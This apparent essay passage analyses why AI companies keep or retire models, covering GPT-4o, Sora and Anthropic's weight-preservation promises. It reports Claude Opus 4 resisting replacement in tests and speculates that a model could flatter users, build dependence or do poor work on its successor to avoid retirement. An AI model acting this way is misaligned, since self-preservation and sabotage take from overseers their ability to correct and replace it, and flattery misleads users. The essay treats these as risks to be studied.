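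In the worked model, such advantages act like a payment for stopping. If a delay costs $1 billion but makes it easier to hire researchers, which the company values at $400 million, its net cost is $600 million. Commercial motives can therefore help bring about a pause, even when the company is sincere about the danger. But the payment is unlikely to grow with the cost of stopping. The same $400 million would cover only 8 per cent of a $5 billion shutdown. The payment would also shrink if competitors adopted the same practice, since recruits would no longer have that reason to prefer Anthropic.

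The strongest evidence for the critics is a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which Politico reported on 16 October. According to techtrenches.dev, only the Department of Commerce could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After criticism, an Anthropic employee said the company would revise the part about state rules. Amodei's November essay goes further and, as the newsletter describes it, would let a government agency block models that passed set capability thresholds without matching safeguards, and let states add stricter rules. The draft bill's requirement of an imminent risk resembles the demand for proof that delayed the shutdown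 at Davis-Besse. Capability thresholds would instead let the agency act before anyone had shown that a particular disaster was imminent.

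## Why some AI models are kept running and others are retired

Companies switch off AI models for commercial reasons much more often than for safety. In its public schedule, *Model deprecations*, Anthropic lists eight versions of Claude that it retired in 2026 and explains that it retires models to make room for new ones. These retirements show how well revenue from customers keeps a model running when safety is not the main concern.

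### GPT-4o leaves, returns and leaves again

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many paying customers protested that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

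A subscriber pays the same fee whichever model they use, so keeping an old model adds to revenue only if people would cancel without it. The protests suggested that some subscribers would cancel.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that its newer models let users choose a friendlier tone, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Users protested again (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but this time OpenAI went ahead.

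The 0.1 per cent figure probably understates the remaining demand for GPT-4o. It seems to cover everyone who uses ChatGPT, but The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who could choose GPT-4o. Even so, OpenAI probably risked losing far fewer subscriptions than in August, when many customers suddenly lost a model they used every day.

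According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March, 26 days after GPT-4o. It was one of the models that OpenAI had improved in response to the protests.

Software developers could keep using GPT-4o for longer through OpenAI's API, which lets their programs send requests to a model. Many have tested their products with one particular version. OpenAI plans to end API access to GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. It gave developers three months' notice, although its policy is to give at least six months for generally available models. A sufficiently valuable customer may be able to keep a model running past its shutdown date by paying for dedicated machines.

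Critics had called one version of GPT-4o so agreeable that it was almost sycophantic, and some users missed that manner when it was gone. Many of the customers who protested the model's removal would presumably have done so even if OpenAI had withdrawn it because its flattery was harming people. OpenAI might have resisted them if it had believed the model was dangerous, but the August reversal shows how quickly customers can get a model restored when the company has no strong reason to keep it retired.

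### What an old model costs

To run a model, a company has to load its weights into the memory of a group of processors, which normally can't serve another model at the same time. The company also needs spare machines for busy hours and breakdowns, and engineers to keep the model working as the surrounding software changes. Much of this expense remains even if few people use the model.

If an old model needed at least 80 processors, renting them at $3 an hour each, the price used earlier, would cost about $2.1 million a year. That is $21 per user if 100,000 people use the model, but $2,100 if only 1,000 do.

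Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* estimates that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models served. The company's schedule in early December 2026 listed 18 models in service and 20 retired since 2024. Bringing back all 20 would roughly double the cost, if the estimate holds for all of the cost. It probably holds better for spare machines and maintenance than for answering requests, because a customer who returns to an old model makes fewer requests to a new one.

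A successor can reverse the incentive to keep an old model running, because the old model's customers can switch to it. Suppose these customers pay $10 million a year, and retiring the old model would save the $2.1 million. If 95 per cent of the business would move to the successor at the same price, the company would lose only $500,000 in sales and should retire the old model. If only 70 per cent would move, it would lose $3 million and should keep it. A company therefore has the most reason to keep an old model when its customers refuse to switch, even if they are few compared with the successor's customers.

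If computing capacity is scarce and the company could use the same 80 processors to earn an extra $6 million from new customers of the successor, it should retire the old model even in the second case. The old model would still be profitable, but the company would earn more by using the processors for the successor.

Companies don't always retire their older models first. Anthropic kept Claude Haiku 3, a small model from March 2024, in service until 20 April 2026, two months longer than the newer Haiku 3.5. Haiku 3 may have lasted longer because it cost customers less per request.

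A company that sells access to another company's model can also retire it before the developer does. GitHub (2026) announced that it would drop Claude Opus 4.6 from its programming assistant Copilot on 1 September, although Anthropic planned to keep the model running on its own service until at least February 2027. GitHub made an exception for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which remained available to individuals with annual subscriptions. Prepaid contracts can therefore keep a model available to customers after the seller would prefer to replace it.

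### Closing Sora to free its computers

OpenAI's video service Sora lost out to a different kind of product. Its app launched in September 2025 and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January downloads had fallen by 45 per cent, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close the service. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April as the end of the app and 24 September as the planned end of developers' access.

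Sora cost around $1 million a day and had about 500,000 users, down from a peak of about a million, according to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. That is roughly $60 per user a month. OpenAI had other reasons to dislike the product, including copyright disputes and worries that low-quality videos would damage its brand.

OpenAI could have afforded to keep Sora running. A million dollars a day is $365 million a year, or about 3 per cent of the $13.1 billion in 2025 revenue reported in City AM's *OpenAI sharpens its focus as Sora falls and funding web tightens*. But OpenAI was short of processors, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of "hard choices" about where to use them. Tangermann's *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning*, which also draws on the Journal, attributes the closure more to the need for computing power for coding and business products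 than to Sora's costs.

Disney's promise of money did not keep Sora running either. Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora's videos and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, but Axios' source said the deal ended before any money changed hands. The planned investment equalled almost three years of Sora's reported costs, but it was for the whole company, so OpenAI could not simply count it as income from Sora.

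Users could object until the closure, as GPT-4o's users had in August, but they were already leaving. Weak demand and a better use for the machines were both reasons to stop, so this example can't show which would have been enough alone.

### Anthropic's promise to keep the weights

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on. The promise lasts at least as long as the company exists.

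Retiring a model takes it away from users who value it and researchers who may want to study it. More speculatively, models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Retirement also raises a safety concern, because some Claude models misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

Anthropic cites the example of Claude Opus 4, which argued for its continued existence in fictional scenarios where it faced being taken offline, especially if its replacement did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but resorted to what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors" when it had no other options. Anthropic hopes that preserving models will make retirement less threatening to them. This fits the argument that a system has less reason to resist if it expects to continue.

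Before retiring a model, Anthropic interviews it about its development and use and records any preferences about future models, but does not promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement, but asked for a standard interview procedure and more help for users who valued particular models. Anthropic developed a procedure and published a trial page of advice for those users.

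Preservation supplements Anthropic's training, which aims to make Claude accept being stopped in any case. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine legitimate decisions to pause, retrain or shut it down, even if Claude rejects the company's reasons for this request. Anthropic also admits that a commercial incentive may affect which traits it encourages in the model.

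Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chat service, and to developers on request (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). In its interview, the model expressed a wish to keep sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter with weekly essays for at least three months. Staff review the essays before posting but do not edit them.

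Anthropic kept Opus 3 available partly because users and researchers were unusually fond of it, and did not promise to do the same for other models. It retired seven more Claude models later in 2026, including Opus 4 on 15 June. Requests to Opus 4 through Anthropic's API now fail, even though its behaviour in tests had helped to justify the commitments.

### Keeping the weights and keeping the model running

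A stored model is a set of files, and it does not respond to requests or pursue goals until someone loads it onto processors again. The table compares the cost of storing a model with the cost of serving it, assuming the weights fill two terabytes, the company keeps three copies at $25 per terabyte per month, and serving the model requires the 80 processors in the earlier example.

| | Weights in storage | Model in service |
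|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Nothing | Answers requests |
| Assumed cost per year | $1,800 | At least $2.1 million |
| What Anthropic undertakes | To keep the files for at least the company's lifetime | Usually not to retire a new model for a year, though the date is tentative |

On these assumptions, storing all 20 retired models would cost $36,000 a year, about 17 seconds of Anthropic's recent sales. Protecting the files from theft costs more, but the company has to protect its newer models anyway. Anthropic calls the commitment a "small and low-cost first step".

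The low cost makes the promise easier to believe, since Anthropic would gain almost nothing by breaking it. Storage might reassure a system that cares only about not being destroyed, but a system that wants its values to keep shaping what people do would still lose its influence to a successor. In Anthropic's tests, the successor's values affected how Opus 4 behaved.

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz praises Anthropic's commitments for going beyond anything he has seen at other AI companies. He thinks much remains to be done, especially to preserve some access to old models. Anthropic hopes to make past models available to the public again once that becomes cheaper and simpler. Occasional access could cost much less than full service, because a company could load an old model for a few hours a month and use the machines for other work the rest of the time.

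Storing a model can also make people more willing to shut it down, because if the alarm proves false, the company can restore the model and lose only some weeks of sales. However, as long as the weights exist, somebody could steal them or decide to run them again. The most drastic shutdown that O'Brien and his co-authors described includes destroying the model and its data, but Anthropic's commitment has no stated exception for a released model that later proves dangerous.

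### Demand as an assurance to an AI system

Customer demand reliably keeps an AI system running only while the system earns more than its replacement would on the same machines. OpenAI restored GPT-4o when removing it threatened subscriptions, then retired it when most users had switched to other models. It closed Sora when it had more valuable uses for the processors. These are only two products from one company, and much of the evidence about motives comes from OpenAI or unnamed sources, but Anthropic's retirements follow a similar pattern. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 a year after the date in its name, and Sonnet 4.5 after 14 months.

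Demand also rewards a model for making itself hard to replace. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back because users were attached to it, though there is no sign that the model cultivated their attachment to avoid retirement. A more capable system that planned ahead could flatter its users, encourage businesses to depend on it, or do poor work when asked to help build its successor. A company that relied on demand to keep such a system cooperative would reward this behavior.

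Contracts can extend the assurance that a model will stay available, as GitHub's annual subscriptions did, but they cover a fixed period and protect the customer. The customer can agree to accept a newer model or a refund instead, and the old model has no part in that decision.
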